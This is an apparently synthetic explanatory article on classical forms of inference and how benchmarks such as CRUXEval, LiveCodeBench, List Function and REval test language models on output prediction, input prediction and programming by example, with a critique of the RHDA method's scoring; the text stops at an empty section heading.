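# Inductive, deductive and abductive reasoning as a framework for evaluating large language models on programming tasks

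## Deduction, induction and abduction, and how a program can pose each

Philosophers commonly sort inferences into three forms. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if its premises are true. Induction goes from particular cases to a general rule, and abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The division is much older than computing, but researchers now use it to test large language models on small programs.

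A program takes an input and produces an output, so a tester can hide any one of the three and ask a model to supply it. Working out the output from the code and the input is called deduction, finding an input that would produce a known output is called abduction, and writing the program from examples of its inputs and outputs is called induction. Zhao and colleagues built a family of tests for each form in 2025, and Absolute Zero, a method in which a model trains on problems it sets itself, uses the same three tasks. How well the names fit depends on what philosophers meant by them, and philosophers have used "abduction" in more than one sense.

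### Aristotle on deduction and induction

The oldest definition of deduction, which still works, is in Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*. He defined a syllogism as a piece of discourse that begins from certain statements and in which "something other than what is stated follows of necessity". Some translators now render his Greek word as "deduction". He added that the premises must be enough by themselves, with no further term from outside. In his model case, if A is true of every B and B is true of every C, then A is true of every C.

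He also substituted terms to show that a conclusion does not follow from its premises. For example, suppose the premises are that every man is an animal and that no horse is a man. Every horse is in fact an animal. If "stone" replaces "horse", both premises are still true, but no stone is an animal. Premises of this form are compatible with opposite conclusions, so they don't establish whether horses or stones are animals.

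Aristotle's *Topics* defines induction as "a passage from individuals to universals". For example, if the skilled pilot is the most effective pilot, and the skilled charioteer the most effective charioteer, then in general the skilled man is best at his own task. *Prior Analytics* gives a stricter version, in which men, horses and mules live long and have no bile, so animals without bile live long. This argument works only if the list of long-lived animals includes every animal without bile. Aristotle accepted this condition, writing that induction of this sort proceeds "through an enumeration of all the cases". If the list is complete, the conclusion follows as surely as in any deduction.

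Most induction works from only some of the possible cases, and this is certainly true of a test built on programs. A function that accepts a string of any length has infinitely many possible inputs, so a handful of examples leaves out nearly all of them.

### Peirce's rule, case and result

The third form, abduction, came from the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce. Before about 1865, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, logicians commonly divided arguments into necessary ones, called deductive, and probable ones, called inductive. Peirce split the probable ones in two. He explained the split in *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (*Popular Science Monthly*, August 1878), reprinted in the posthumous collection *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923).

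His method was to take a deduction apart and rearrange it. A deduction, he said, applies a rule to a case and states the result. His example was a bag of beans:

| Inference | Known | Also known | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white | Case: these beans came from this bag | Result: these beans are white |
| Induction | Case: these beans came from this bag | Result: these beans are white | Rule: every bean in this bag is white |
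| Hypothesis | Rule: every bean in this bag is white | Result: these beans are white | Case: these beans came from this bag |

At the time, Peirce used "hypothesis" for what he later called abduction. In his example, he walks into a room with several bags of beans and sees a handful of white beans on the table. After some searching, he finds a bag that holds only white beans and infers, as "a fair guess", that the handful came from it. The scheme has no fourth form because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, exchanging the rule and the case only reorders the premises of the deduction.

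The rule need not cover every bean. If two-thirds of the beans in the bag are white, then about two-thirds of a random handful will probably be white. Peirce counted this as deduction, although its conclusion is only probable. Someone who knows nothing about the bag and finds that two-thirds of a random handful are white can infer that about two-thirds of the beans in the bag are probably white. This is induction, which Peirce described as "rowing up the current of deductive sequence".

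Induction and hypothesis both go beyond their premises, but Peirce distinguished them by the kind of fact inferred. An induction extends what someone has observed to similar things that nobody has examined. A hypothesis is a conclusion that something exists which is "quite different from anything observed", and from which the observation would follow by known laws. Peirce also described hypothesis as reasoning from effect to cause. For example, when people find fish fossils far inland, they suppose that the sea once covered the land, though nobody saw the sea there.

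Peirce's best illustration is an anonymous note written on a torn piece of paper. In a suspect's desk, to which only he has access, investigators find another piece whose torn edge fits the note exactly. Induction would justify concluding only that the two edges also match in finer irregularities that nobody has yet checked. Concluding that the suspect wrote the note requires hypothesis, which Peirce called a "bolder and more perilous" step and considered a weak kind of argument in general.

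He later became less fond of the bean scheme. In the manuscript of his *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), published on FromThePage, he still held that the three processes are entirely different. But he said that defining induction and abduction through the syllogism gives little idea of their real nature, except to people who have studied syllogisms very deeply. He also admitted that one of his own papers had confused abduction with a variety of induction. These doubts are relevant to the programming tests, which follow the 1878 scheme, in which two parts are known and the reasoner supplies the missing one.

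### Two readings of abduction

In Peirce's later version of abduction, from *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments* (1903), someone observes a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course", so there is reason to suspect that A is true. *Peircean abduction* (Paavola, 2005) matches this form to the bean example: the surprising fact is the result, the conditional statement is the rule, and A is the case.

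The form of abduction had changed little, but its role had. In 1878 Peirce treated it as a weak way of supporting a conclusion. From about the 1890s he treated it as the first stage of an inquiry, which supplies the ideas. The inquirer then uses deduction to work out what else would be true if the hypothesis were right, and induction to judge the hypothesis by how those predictions turn out. The conclusion of an abduction is asserted "only problematically or conjecturally".

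Harry Frankfurt raised a difficulty with this in 1958, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets out. If abduction is where new hypotheses come from, the hypothesis A should first appear in the conclusion. But A is already in the second premise, so whoever reasons this way must have thought of it beforehand. Peirce saw this himself, and wrote that nobody can conjecture A until its whole content is present in that premise. According to Paavola, Peirce explained where hypotheses come from partly by a guessing instinct. He argued that science could never have made progress if people had to try hypotheses at random.

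Perhaps, then, abduction picks out which hypotheses deserve a test. Frankfurt considered this reading and rejected it because infinitely many hypotheses may account for any given fact, so abduction would not narrow them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this objection assumes a hypothesis accounts for a fact whenever the fact follows from it, and hardly any philosopher of science now thinks that is enough for an explanation. If "a matter of course" means that the hypothesis explains the fact satisfactorily, only a few hypotheses may qualify. This reply seems good, and it will matter for programs, because it is easy to check that an output follows from an input but much harder to say what it would mean for the input to explain the output.

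The other reading comes from Gilbert Harman, who introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* reproduces the passage in which he said that it corresponded "approximately" to what others called abduction. On Harman's account, a person starts from the premise that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other, and concludes that it is true. There will usually be several candidates, so the person must first be able to reject the rivals. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, notes that Harman wrote two sentences on what makes one explanation better than another. He mentioned simplicity, plausibility, how much a hypothesis explains and whether it is ad hoc, but defined none of them.

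One of Peirce's examples shows how much the two readings differ. On landing at a port in a Turkish province, he met a man on horseback with four horsemen holding a canopy over his head. He could think of nobody but the governor of the province who would receive such an honour, so he inferred that this was the governor. The *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* chapter observes that the example includes no rival hypothesis. Peirce considers the inference complete, but Harman would want to know who else might ride under a canopy and why it was not one of them.

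The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011, revised 2025) distinguishes two senses of the word. Abduction in the historical sense is explanatory reasoning that generates hypotheses, while in the modern and now more common sense it is explanatory reasoning that justifies them. The idea of a best explanation, central to the modern sense, appears nowhere in Peirce's writings on the subject. The modern sense also has a weakness, as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out, because the best explanation someone has thought of may only be the best of a bad lot.

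The encyclopedia also distinguishes induction from abduction differently from Peirce. Both go beyond their premises, but induction rests only on observed frequencies or statistics, while abduction rests on what would explain the evidence. Suppose someone has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour, and concludes that all elephants are grey. The conclusion is an induction if it rests on the count alone, and an abduction if it rests on the thought that all elephants being grey would best explain the count. Harman went further and argued that generalising from observed cases is justified only when it is an inference to the best explanation. On either view, an induction and an abduction can have the same premises and conclusion, so nobody can tell from the answer alone which inference produced it.

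Deduction is easier to tell apart, because no new premise can undo a valid deduction. Abduction lacks this guarantee. Suppose Tim and Harry had a terrible row, and someone now sees them jogging together. The natural explanation is that they are friends again. If it then turns out that they are former business partners who still have money matters to settle, that conclusion no longer looks safe, even though every earlier premise is still true.

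### The program triple

To turn Peirce's scheme into a programming test, replace the rule about the bag with a program. A program triple consists of a program p, an input i and the output o that the program returns for it, so that o = p(i). The program stands where the rule stood, the input is the case and the output is the result. Hiding each part in turn gives three tasks:

| Hidden part | What the model sees | Task | Form of inference |
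|---|---|---|---|
| Output | p and i | Output prediction: state o without running p | Deduction |
| Input | p and o | Input prediction: state some i for which p(i) = o | Abduction |
| Program | Several pairs of inputs and outputs | Programming by example: write a program that fits the pairs and also works on unseen inputs | Induction |

A one-line function in the programming language Python is enough to show all three:

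```python
def f(s):
    return s.rstrip("a").rstrip("e")
```

The function takes a string s and applies `rstrip("a")`, then `rstrip("e")`. The first removes letters from the right-hand end of the string until it reaches a character that is not an a. The second does the same for the letter e.

Suppose that the input is "xxxxaaee" and the task is to predict the output. The first operation, `rstrip("a")`, removes nothing, because the string ends in e. Then `rstrip("e")` removes both e's, so f("xxxxaaee") = "xxxxaa". The two a's survive because they were not at the end of the string when `rstrip("a")` ran. A reader could easily mistake the function for one that removes any a's and e's from the end, which would give "xxxx". Given the meaning of the code, no other output than "xxxxaa" is possible, and this is the necessity that Aristotle's definition requires.

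For input prediction, the model sees the same code and the output "xxxxaa", and has to name a string that f would turn into it. For programming by example, it never sees the code. It sees pairs such as these, and has to write a function that produces them:

- "xxxxaaee" becomes "xxxxaa"
- "banana" becomes "banan"
- "tea" becomes "t"

The tester then runs the model's function on held-out inputs, which are inputs that the model has not seen.

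Peirce described something very close to this last task. A physicist measures the volume of a fixed mass of water at a few temperatures. The measurements suggest that the volume v depends on the temperature t by a formula such as v = 1 + at + bt² + ct³. The physicist checks this idea against measurements at other, randomly chosen temperatures, and then finds the values of a, b and c that fit best. Peirce called this an induction. He called the result an empirical formula because no hypothesis explains why it holds. In programming by example, the function the model writes corresponds to the formula, and the held-out inputs correspond to the other temperatures.

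More recent definitions help show what the tasks leave out. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning in language models, defines all three forms in symbols. Reasoning is deductive if each step and the final answer follow logically from the question and the preceding steps. Inductive reasoning is a search for the simplest rule h such that h(x) = y for every observed pair of x and y. Abductive reasoning is a search for the hypothesis H that is most probable given an observation O and background knowledge B, provided that O can be derived from B and H together.

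In input prediction, the program is the background knowledge, the output is the observation, and the hypothesis is that the input was a certain string. The condition in the definition then becomes p(i) = o, and the task tests only that. A strange input that gives the right output scores the same as a likely one, so the model doesn't need to compare candidates. This puts the task closer to Peirce's reading of abduction than to Harman's or the survey's own. Programming by example also tests only part of the definition of induction. Its examples are the same as in the definition, but the held-out inputs test whether the model's program generalises, and nobody measures whether it is the simplest one that fits the examples.

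### Why testers use programs, and how they score the answers

Everyday abduction is hard to test because markers must judge which explanation is best, and they could disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of finding a dirty plate, breadcrumbs, jam and an empty milk carton on the kitchen table in the morning. Someone in the house probably had a midnight snack, but a burglar might have stopped for a bite, or a housemate might have arranged the scene as a joke.

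When a task is built on a program, an automatic checker can mark the model's answer, usually by running code, which takes a fraction of a second for a short function. For output prediction, the checker compares the answer with the program's actual output. For input prediction, it runs the program on the model's input and compares the result with the target, so it needs no list of acceptable answers. For programming by example, it runs the model's program on the held-out inputs. Such checks probably fit Peirce's view in *Pragmatism* that a hypothesis is admissible only so far as experiment can verify it.

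Programs also make it easy to produce many questions. A tester can collect functions or have a language model write them, run each on a hundred inputs and record the outputs. Each triple of function, input and output gives one output question and one input question, and all the input-output pairs from one function together give a program question. But the functions have to finish quickly and return the same output every time, so those that depend on the date, the network or random numbers are awkward to use. This favours short, self-contained functions like f, which are a small part of what programmers write.

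A benchmark is a set of such questions with a fixed way of scoring them. Testers give the same benchmark to several models to compare their scores. A common score is pass@1, the share of questions that a model gets right with a single attempt. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Testers therefore often collect several answers to each question and take the average. If 7 of 10 answers to a question are right, that question scores 0.7, and pass@1 is the average of these scores over all questions. Pass@5 counts a question as solved if at least one of five attempts is right. It can never be lower than pass@1 for the same model and questions, so comparing one model's pass@5 with another's pass@1 would be a mistake.

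The score also depends on how much the model writes before it answers. The intermediate steps it writes are called its chain of thought. For f, a useful chain of thought would include the string after the first operation and after the second, much like the working above. Many current models have a reasoning setting, often with levels such as low and high, that controls how much of this work they do. The same model can score quite differently at two levels, so a pass@1 figure is hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

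Whether the model had any tools is just as important. In a model-only evaluation, it cannot search or run code. A model with a Python interpreter could answer the output question by calling f("xxxxaaee") and copying the result, without working through either operation itself.

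## The 2025 study that built a test family for each form of inference

In *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Reflective Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave each of the three tasks its own family of benchmarks. They ran all of them on GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. They also proposed a method for raising the scores, in which the model writes a hypothesis, splits it into steps, runs it and corrects it. The method scored highest on every test, but often by only a few questions. In the deduction tests, it led because it received feedback that plain prompting did not.

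### Between recall and reasoning

Zhao and colleagues chose code because they think it draws on memory and reasoning together. They start from a view in psychology that people reason by retrieving relevant information from memory and drawing inferences from it. On this view, the line between remembering and reasoning is somewhat arbitrary, and they believe language models don't clearly separate the two either.

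To answer a question about a program, a model has to recall the programming language's syntax from training and then work out what the program does, or what a new program should do. Zhao and colleagues therefore place code tasks between pure recall and pure reasoning. They argue for this placement but don't directly measure how much recall a given question needs.

### Three families and eight tests

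They write the running of a program as a step from an input I to an output O by way of a program P. M stands for the model, and a tilde marks the part that the model supplies, which may be wrong:

| Family | Notation | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive | M(I, O) → P̃ | List Function, MiniARC, RobustFill, DeepCoder |
| Deductive | M(I, P) → Õ | CRUXEval, LiveCodeBench |
| Abductive | M(O, P) → Ĩ | CRUXEval, LiveCodeBench |

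The study calls each family a "meta-benchmark". There are eight tests in total because CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench each count twice, once with the output hidden and once with the input hidden.

The four inductive tests are all programming by example, but they use different kinds of data:

| Test | Data | Tasks | Examples shown | Held-out inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List Function | Lists of numbers: [2, 4, 8, 10] becomes [3, 5, 9, 11] | 250 | 8 | 8 |
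| MiniARC | Coloured 5 × 5 grids, written as numbers | 130 | 3 | 3 |
| RobustFill | Text: "January" becomes "jan" | 22 | 5 | 5 |
| DeepCoder | Lists of whole numbers | 96 | 3 | 3 |

List Function comes from research on how people learn rules about lists. MiniARC is a smaller version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to find a change such as swapping colours or flipping rows. The model writes Python for these two tests. RobustFill and DeepCoder each use a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task. The model has to learn this language from the prompt.

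For deduction and abduction, CRUXEval supplies 800 Python functions. Each has at most 13 lines and no complex arithmetic, according to the *CRUXEval* paper. LiveCodeBench supplies 102 programming competition questions, which Zhao and colleagues chose by date so that GPT-4o would not have trained on them.

### The DeepCoder example, line by line

One DeepCoder program shows what an inductive task asks for. It first appeared in the work of Balog, Gaunt and colleagues (2016), in *DeepCoder*, and it takes a list of twelve numbers:

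| Line | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a ← [int] | Reads the input | [-17, -3, 4, 11, 0, -5, -9, 13, 6, 6, -8, 11] |
| b ← FILTER (<0) a | Keeps the negative numbers | [-17, -3, -5, -9, -8] |
| c ← MAP (*4) b | Multiplies each by 4 | [-68, -12, -20, -36, -32] |
| d ← SORT c | Sorts from lowest to highest | [-68, -36, -32, -20, -12] |
| e ← REVERSE d | Reverses the order | [-12, -20, -32, -36, -68] |

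Zhao and colleagues misprint the last line as REVERSE b. That would reverse the unsorted negative numbers and return [-8, -9, -5, -3, -17] instead of the output they give.

In the test, the model sees only the first and last lists and has to recover the steps between them. Balog and colleagues pointed out that the output contains several clues. Its numbers are all negative, divisible by 4 and in decreasing order, and each is a multiple of a number in the input. But one pair isn't enough to identify the rule. The input happens to have exactly five negative numbers, so a rule that kept the five smallest numbers, whatever their sign, would fit equally well. More examples help to rule out such coincidences, and the held-out inputs catch those that remain.

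For the original DeepCoder system, Balog and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate which functions a program was likely to contain, and a conventional search then tried combinations of them. Zhao and colleagues instead ask a language model to write the whole program.

### How the method works

Zhao and colleagues call their method Reflective Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment, or RHDA. In an inductive task, the model first proposes a rule as a numbered series of steps, called sub-hypotheses. It then translates the steps into a program, and an interpreter runs the program on the examples. If any output is wrong, the model receives feedback, reconsiders each step and submits an amended rule. The tester sets the maximum number of rounds and the number of candidate rules.

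One List Function task includes these examples:

- [0, 8, 3, 9] becomes [0, 8]
- [6, 1] becomes []
- [4, 8, 7] becomes [4]

Dropping the last two numbers explains all three examples. GPT-4o's first rule treated the number 9 as special, and its program returned [0, 8, 3, 9] unchanged. After feedback, the model wrote a second program that fixed this example by removing the last two numbers, but it also returned an empty list whenever fewer than two numbers remained. Zhao and colleagues present this program as correct, but it breaks another example by turning [4, 8, 7] into [] instead of [4].

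The study found that amendment often fails, mostly because the model stays close to its first hypothesis. In another List Function task, [2, 8] becomes [8] and [3, 2, 1, 0, 7, 8] becomes [2, 1, 0]. GPT-4o first proposed removing the first number, then made only a small change, proposing to remove the first and the last. Neither rule fits both examples. One rule that fits both is to treat the first number as the maximum number of following items to keep.

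For the other two families, the hypothesis is a step-by-step account of what the given program does. The model uses this account to predict an output or an input, and the interpreter checks the prediction. Zhao and colleagues also tried RHDA in VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores. RHDA reduced the average number of invalid actions per chore from 2.1 to 1.1 across 52 chores.

### What GPT-4o scored on induction

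Most inductive tasks have several held-out inputs, so there are two ways to count success. Raw accuracy is the share of held-out inputs that the model gets right. Task accuracy is the share of tasks in which the model gets every held-out input right. Zhao and colleagues took this second measure from *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The table gives task accuracy in percent for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which far stronger models have since replaced.

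| Method | List Function | MiniARC | RobustFill | DeepCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no program | 38.0 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 10.4 |
| One program | 33.6 | 8.5 | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Best of three programs | 41.2 | 9.2 | 26.1 | 26.0 |
| Self-refine, two rounds | 41.6 | 8.5 | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| RHDA, two rounds, one candidate | 41.2 | 10.8 | 30.4 | 24.0 |
| RHDA, two rounds, three candidates | 48.8 | 13.9 | 34.8 | 29.2 |

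In the first row, the better method depends on the measure. When GPT-4o predicted each output directly from the examples, it got 64.9% of the held-out List Function outputs right, compared with 58.4% using RHDA. But it completed only 38.0% of the tasks, compared with 48.8% using RHDA. Direct prediction also produces no program, so it is not really programming by example.

Zhao and colleagues report that RHDA beat the next-best method by 5.9% to 33.3%. These are relative figures, and they look less impressive as counts of tasks. The 33.3% is the difference between eight RobustFill tasks and six. On MiniARC, RHDA solved 18 tasks and direct answering solved 17. Its lead on DeepCoder was three tasks, and only on List Function was it large, at 122 tasks against 104. (The RobustFill percentages fit a total of 23 tasks, although Zhao and colleagues list 22.)

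RHDA also called the model more often than self-refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. With three candidates, RHDA averaged between five and six calls per task, while self-refine averaged fewer than two. With a single candidate, RHDA solved one task fewer than self-refine on each of List Function and DeepCoder, three more on MiniARC and two more on RobustFill. So most of its advantage over self-refine probably came from the extra candidates.

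Splitting the hypothesis into steps seems to have helped GPT-4o, since its task accuracy on DeepCoder was only 9.4% when Zhao and colleagues removed the splitting. Other evidence is less favourable. Qiu and colleagues had already used a loop of proposing, running and refining rules, without requiring the model to split them. With three rounds and one candidate, the older GPT-4 reached 52.8% on List Function in their study, against 44.0% for GPT-4o with RHDA and the same number of tries. RHDA did better on MiniARC, with 11.5% against 6.9%. The models and prompts differed, so this comparison can't establish whether splitting helps.

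The value of splitting also varied between models. On List Function, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when it wrote split hypotheses than when it wrote a program directly (42.4% against 39.2%), but Llama 3.1 did worse (20.4% against 26.8%). Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, found something similar when they trained one model to propose intermediate results and another to write the code for each step. On DeepCoder, intermediate results taken from the reference program were not always the most useful ones. The system solved more tasks when the first model was trained on what the second could handle, including some that it failed when given the reference steps. How well a split works therefore depends partly on the model that solves the pieces.

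### What the feedback reveals in deduction

CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench ask for a single answer to each question, so their scores are simple percentages. For GPT-4o, Zhao and colleagues report:

| Method | Deduction, CRUXEval | Deduction, LiveCodeBench | Abduction, CRUXEval | Abduction, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 68.8 | 41.2 | 63.5 | 51.0 |
| Chain of thought | 89.1 | 83.1 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
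| Self-consistency | 71.1 | 36.3 | 64.3 | 54.9 |
| Self-refine | 80.4 | 63.7 | 74.5 | 65.7 |
| Chain of code | 85.6 | 81.4 | 76.1 | 61.8 |
| RHDA without feedback | 86.6 | 71.3 | 77.1 | 60.8 |
| RHDA with feedback | 90.6 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 71.6 |

Self-consistency draws several answers and combines them, and chain of code asks the model to reason in pseudocode.

In deduction, Zhao and colleagues report that RHDA improves on the standard prompt by up to 104%, a figure that comes from LiveCodeBench. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting achieves most of that improvement. RHDA correctly answers 12 more questions than chain of thought out of 800 on CRUXEval, and about one more out of 102 on LiveCodeBench.

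Even this small lead depends on the feedback, since splitting the hypothesis produced no lead by itself. For all four models that Zhao and colleagues tried, RHDA scored below chain of thought on both deductive tests without feedback and above it with feedback.

Feedback is a serious problem in a test of output prediction because running the program gives the answer. In one CRUXEval question, a function extends the list [1, 2, 3] by calling itself. GPT-4o first predicted [1, 2, 3, 1], then corrected this to [1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3] after the interpreter checked it. The model could have found the mistake by tracing the code again, but it would not have known to look for one if the interpreter had not checked its prediction.

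It is unclear how much information the feedback gave the model, because the prompt that Zhao and colleagues published has a blank slot for it. Qiu and colleagues filled theirs with the input, the expected output and the model's own output, but in a deductive task the expected output would reveal the answer. Most likely, the model was told only that its prediction was wrong. On CRUXEval, GPT-4o got 107 questions wrong without feedback and 75 wrong with it, and a model that could see the answers would surely have corrected more than that.

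That is still a considerable advantage, because the model gets a second attempt exactly when the first one is wrong. Its score is therefore closer to pass@2 than to pass@1, while chain of thought had one attempt. Zhao and colleagues did not give chain of thought a second attempt on the same terms, which a fair comparison would require.

Feedback is less of a problem in the other two families. In induction, the prompt already contains the expected outputs for the examples, and the held-out inputs stay hidden. In abduction, running the program on a guessed input shows whether the guess works but doesn't supply one that does. Both still involve tool use. Qiu and colleagues warned that their method could not be compared directly with methods that lack an interpreter, and the warning also applies to RHDA.

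### Comparing the families

Zhao and colleagues report that abduction was between 8.20% and 25.52% worse than deduction on CRUXEval. These are relative differences, with the abductive score as the base. RHDA scored 90.62 on deduction and 83.75 on abduction, and dividing the first by the second gives 1.082, hence the 8.20%. Chain of thought scored 89.12 and 71.00, which gives the 25.52%. In percentage points, the differences are 6.9 and 18.1.

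The study describes RHDA's fall as minimal and as a sign of robustness, but it wasn't the smallest. Scores fell by only 5.3 points with the standard prompt and 5.9 with self-refine.

Abduction wasn't always harder than deduction. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o scored higher on abduction with the standard prompt, self-consistency and self-refine. Llama 3.1 scored higher on abduction in both tests even with a chain of thought, at 53.1% against 40.3% on CRUXEval. Much of GPT-4o's gap between the two came from how it was prompted. Asking for a chain of thought raised its CRUXEval score by 20 points in deduction and 7.5 in abduction, perhaps because a program can be traced line by line forwards but often not backwards.

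The same scores bear on the claim about recall. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o did far better in deduction on CRUXEval than on LiveCodeBench, and Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the absence of LiveCodeBench questions from the internet. But LiveCodeBench's competition programs may be harder to trace than CRUXEval's short functions. With a chain of thought, Alibaba's Qwen-max did better on LiveCodeBench (86.3%) than on CRUXEval (81.1%), which would be surprising if recall were the main reason for GPT-4o's gap.

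The deduction and abduction scores can be compared because both tests use the same functions. The inductive tests use different programs, and two of them use languages the model has to learn from the prompt. Their scoring is also stricter, since a List Function task counts only if the model's program is right on all eight held-out inputs, while a CRUXEval question needs one right answer. GPT-4o's scores of 90.6% on CRUXEval and 29.2% on DeepCoder therefore don't show that it was three times better at deduction than induction.

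## Deduction: predicting what a program will output

Output prediction fits the name "deduction" better than the other two tasks fit "induction" and "abduction". The code, the input and the rules of the programming language are the premises, and the output is the conclusion. If the program is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing with the same input, those premises allow only one output. Gao, Peng and Ren (2025), in *ReMind*, call the task "deductive code reasoning", and *More* (2026), a paper on models that train themselves, also classifies it as deduction.

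### Running a program as a proof

Computer scientists can write a language's rules as rules of inference, each with premises and a conclusion. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, did this for a small version of the language C. Suppose that x is 2 and the next line of the program is x = x + 3. Slightly simplified, the derivation goes like this:

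| Rule | Premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a variable | x is 2 | The line becomes x = 2 + 3 |
| Add two numbers | 2 + 3 = 5 | The line becomes x = 5 |
| Assign a value | The right-hand side is a single number | x is now 5 |

Each conclusion feeds into the next step. A loop that runs a thousand times makes the proof longer but no less certain.

Most tests leave the rules of Python out of the prompt, so the model has to remember them. The function f from earlier applies `rstrip("a")` and then `rstrip("e")`. Someone who believed that `rstrip` removes only one letter would conclude that f("xxxxaaee") is "xxxxaae". The reasoning would be valid, but the answer would be wrong because a premise was false. A wrong output can therefore come from poor knowledge of Python as well as from poor deduction.

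Thimmaiah and colleagues put the programming language's rules in the prompt, then changed some of them, for example by making + mean subtraction. A model that reasoned only from the rules it was given should have coped with the changes. Under the ordinary rules, the 11 models they tested predicted the final values of a program's variables with up to 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the rules changed or the programs became more complicated. The models seem to have relied partly on the usual meaning of +, which was no longer one of the premises.

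### CRUXEval, from 81% to 99%

*CRUXEval*, published by researchers at MIT and Meta in January 2024, is still one of the most widely used tests of output prediction. The team, led by Alex Gu, used Meta's programming model, Code Llama 34B, to write the functions for the test. Each time, they gave the model the name of one of 69 Python library functions for handling strings, lists and dictionaries, and had it write a new function that used it, along with five test inputs. This produced 102,000 functions and 489,306 input-output pairs.

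The team then kept only functions that met certain conditions:

- The code is between 75 and 300 characters long and uses all its arguments.
- It has no decimal numbers or ordinary division, and any other operation on whole numbers involves at least one number no greater than 3.
- It finishes within two seconds without an error.
- It always gives the same output, imports nothing and has no side effects.

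CRUXEval is designed to ask questions that a good programmer could answer in about a minute without writing anything down. It uses 800 functions chosen at random from those that passed its filters, enough to keep the sampling error in a model's score to about 1.5 points.

These conditions suit a test of deduction. Each question has one right answer, and a model is unlikely to fail only because it can't do long multiplication. But the conditions also keep every proof short.

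GPT-4, the best model in the original study, predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered immediately and 81% with a chain of thought. When it predicted inputs instead, it got 67% and 75% right. The function f comes from this study, and GPT-4 gave the tempting wrong answer, "xxxx". Even with a chain of thought, it got 54 of the output questions wrong on all ten attempts.

About two years later, the best models made almost no errors. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) tested models on 684 of the functions. GPT-5.2 scored 99.12% and Gemini 3 Pro 99.10%, but GPT-5.2's score fell by about 20 points when the inputs were changed.

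### Right answers from wrong steps

Even a score of 99% doesn't establish that a model is deducing its answers. The output follows necessarily from the program, but the model may have reached it some other way, and the checker sees only the answer. Some answers are easy to guess. One CRUXEval function can return only "Half Life" or "Not found", so a coin toss would be right half the time. (GPT-4 with a chain of thought was consistently wrong.)

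A model can also make a mistake while tracing a program and still predict the right output. Gao and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the smallest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The function keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it is positive, and records the lowest total so far, starting from infinity. For the list [100, -33, 32, -1, 0, -2], it returns -33.

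DeepSeek-V3 wrongly evaluated the first number, 100, as not less than infinity, so it left the record at infinity instead of lowering it to 100. This didn't affect the final answer, because the next total, -33, is lower than either. The final answer was wrong only because the model made another mistake on the last number and replaced -33 with -4. Without that second mistake, its answer would have been marked correct even though the derivation was invalid.

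The obvious remedy is to test the steps too. A program has a definite state after every line, which a tester can record by running it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM*, built a benchmark called REval on this idea. It has 3,152 problems based on two collections of hand-written Python, HumanEval and ClassEval. Each problem gives a program, an input and a particular line, and there are four kinds of question. The scores are percentages:

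| Question | Average of 15 models | GPT-4 Turbo | Code Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this line run? | 61.0 | 88.4 | 54.3 |
| What are a variable's value and type after it? | 35.6 | 71.4 | 25.0 |
| Which line runs next? | 19.4 | 57.7 | 5.6 |
| What is the output? | 61.8 | 82.6 | 58.2 |

One problem uses a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number, here 15. The function loops through the numbers from 2 to 15 and updates its result whenever it finds a prime factor. The model has to predict which line runs immediately after an update. The program returns to the top of the loop, because the updates happen at 3 and 5 and there are still numbers left to try. GPT-4 Turbo got this right, but GPT-3.5 and Code Llama 34B both chose the line below the update, which returns the result.

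Code Llama 7B correctly predicted 58.2% of outputs but only 5.6% of next lines, so it almost certainly wasn't tracing most of the programs. HumanEval's functions come with descriptions of what they do, and the model may often have worked out the output from those.

Chen and colleagues also gave each model a consistency score. They put the four questions in the order shown, reasoning that each one requires the knowledge needed for the one before. A model earns 1 point if all four answers are right, 1/2 if only the last is wrong, 1/4 if only the last two are wrong and 1/8 if only the first is right. Every other pattern earns nothing, including a correct output after a wrong variable value. They averaged the points and multiplied by 100. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.5, and the average across the models was 10.3.

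These scores make the models look less consistent than they were. A model that always got only the first question right would be perfectly consistent on this definition, but would score 12.5. The later questions also don't always depend on the earlier ones. In code with no branches or loops, a model can know which line comes next without knowing the value of any variable.

Thimmaiah and colleagues set a harder test, asking models for the whole trace, including every rule and every state. Only a handful of the models got any trace completely right, and the best got 35% right.

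A correct trace is good evidence of deduction, but a model can deduce an output without one. For example, a mathematician can prove the sum a loop will compute without tracing each step.

### Checkpoints in a longer run

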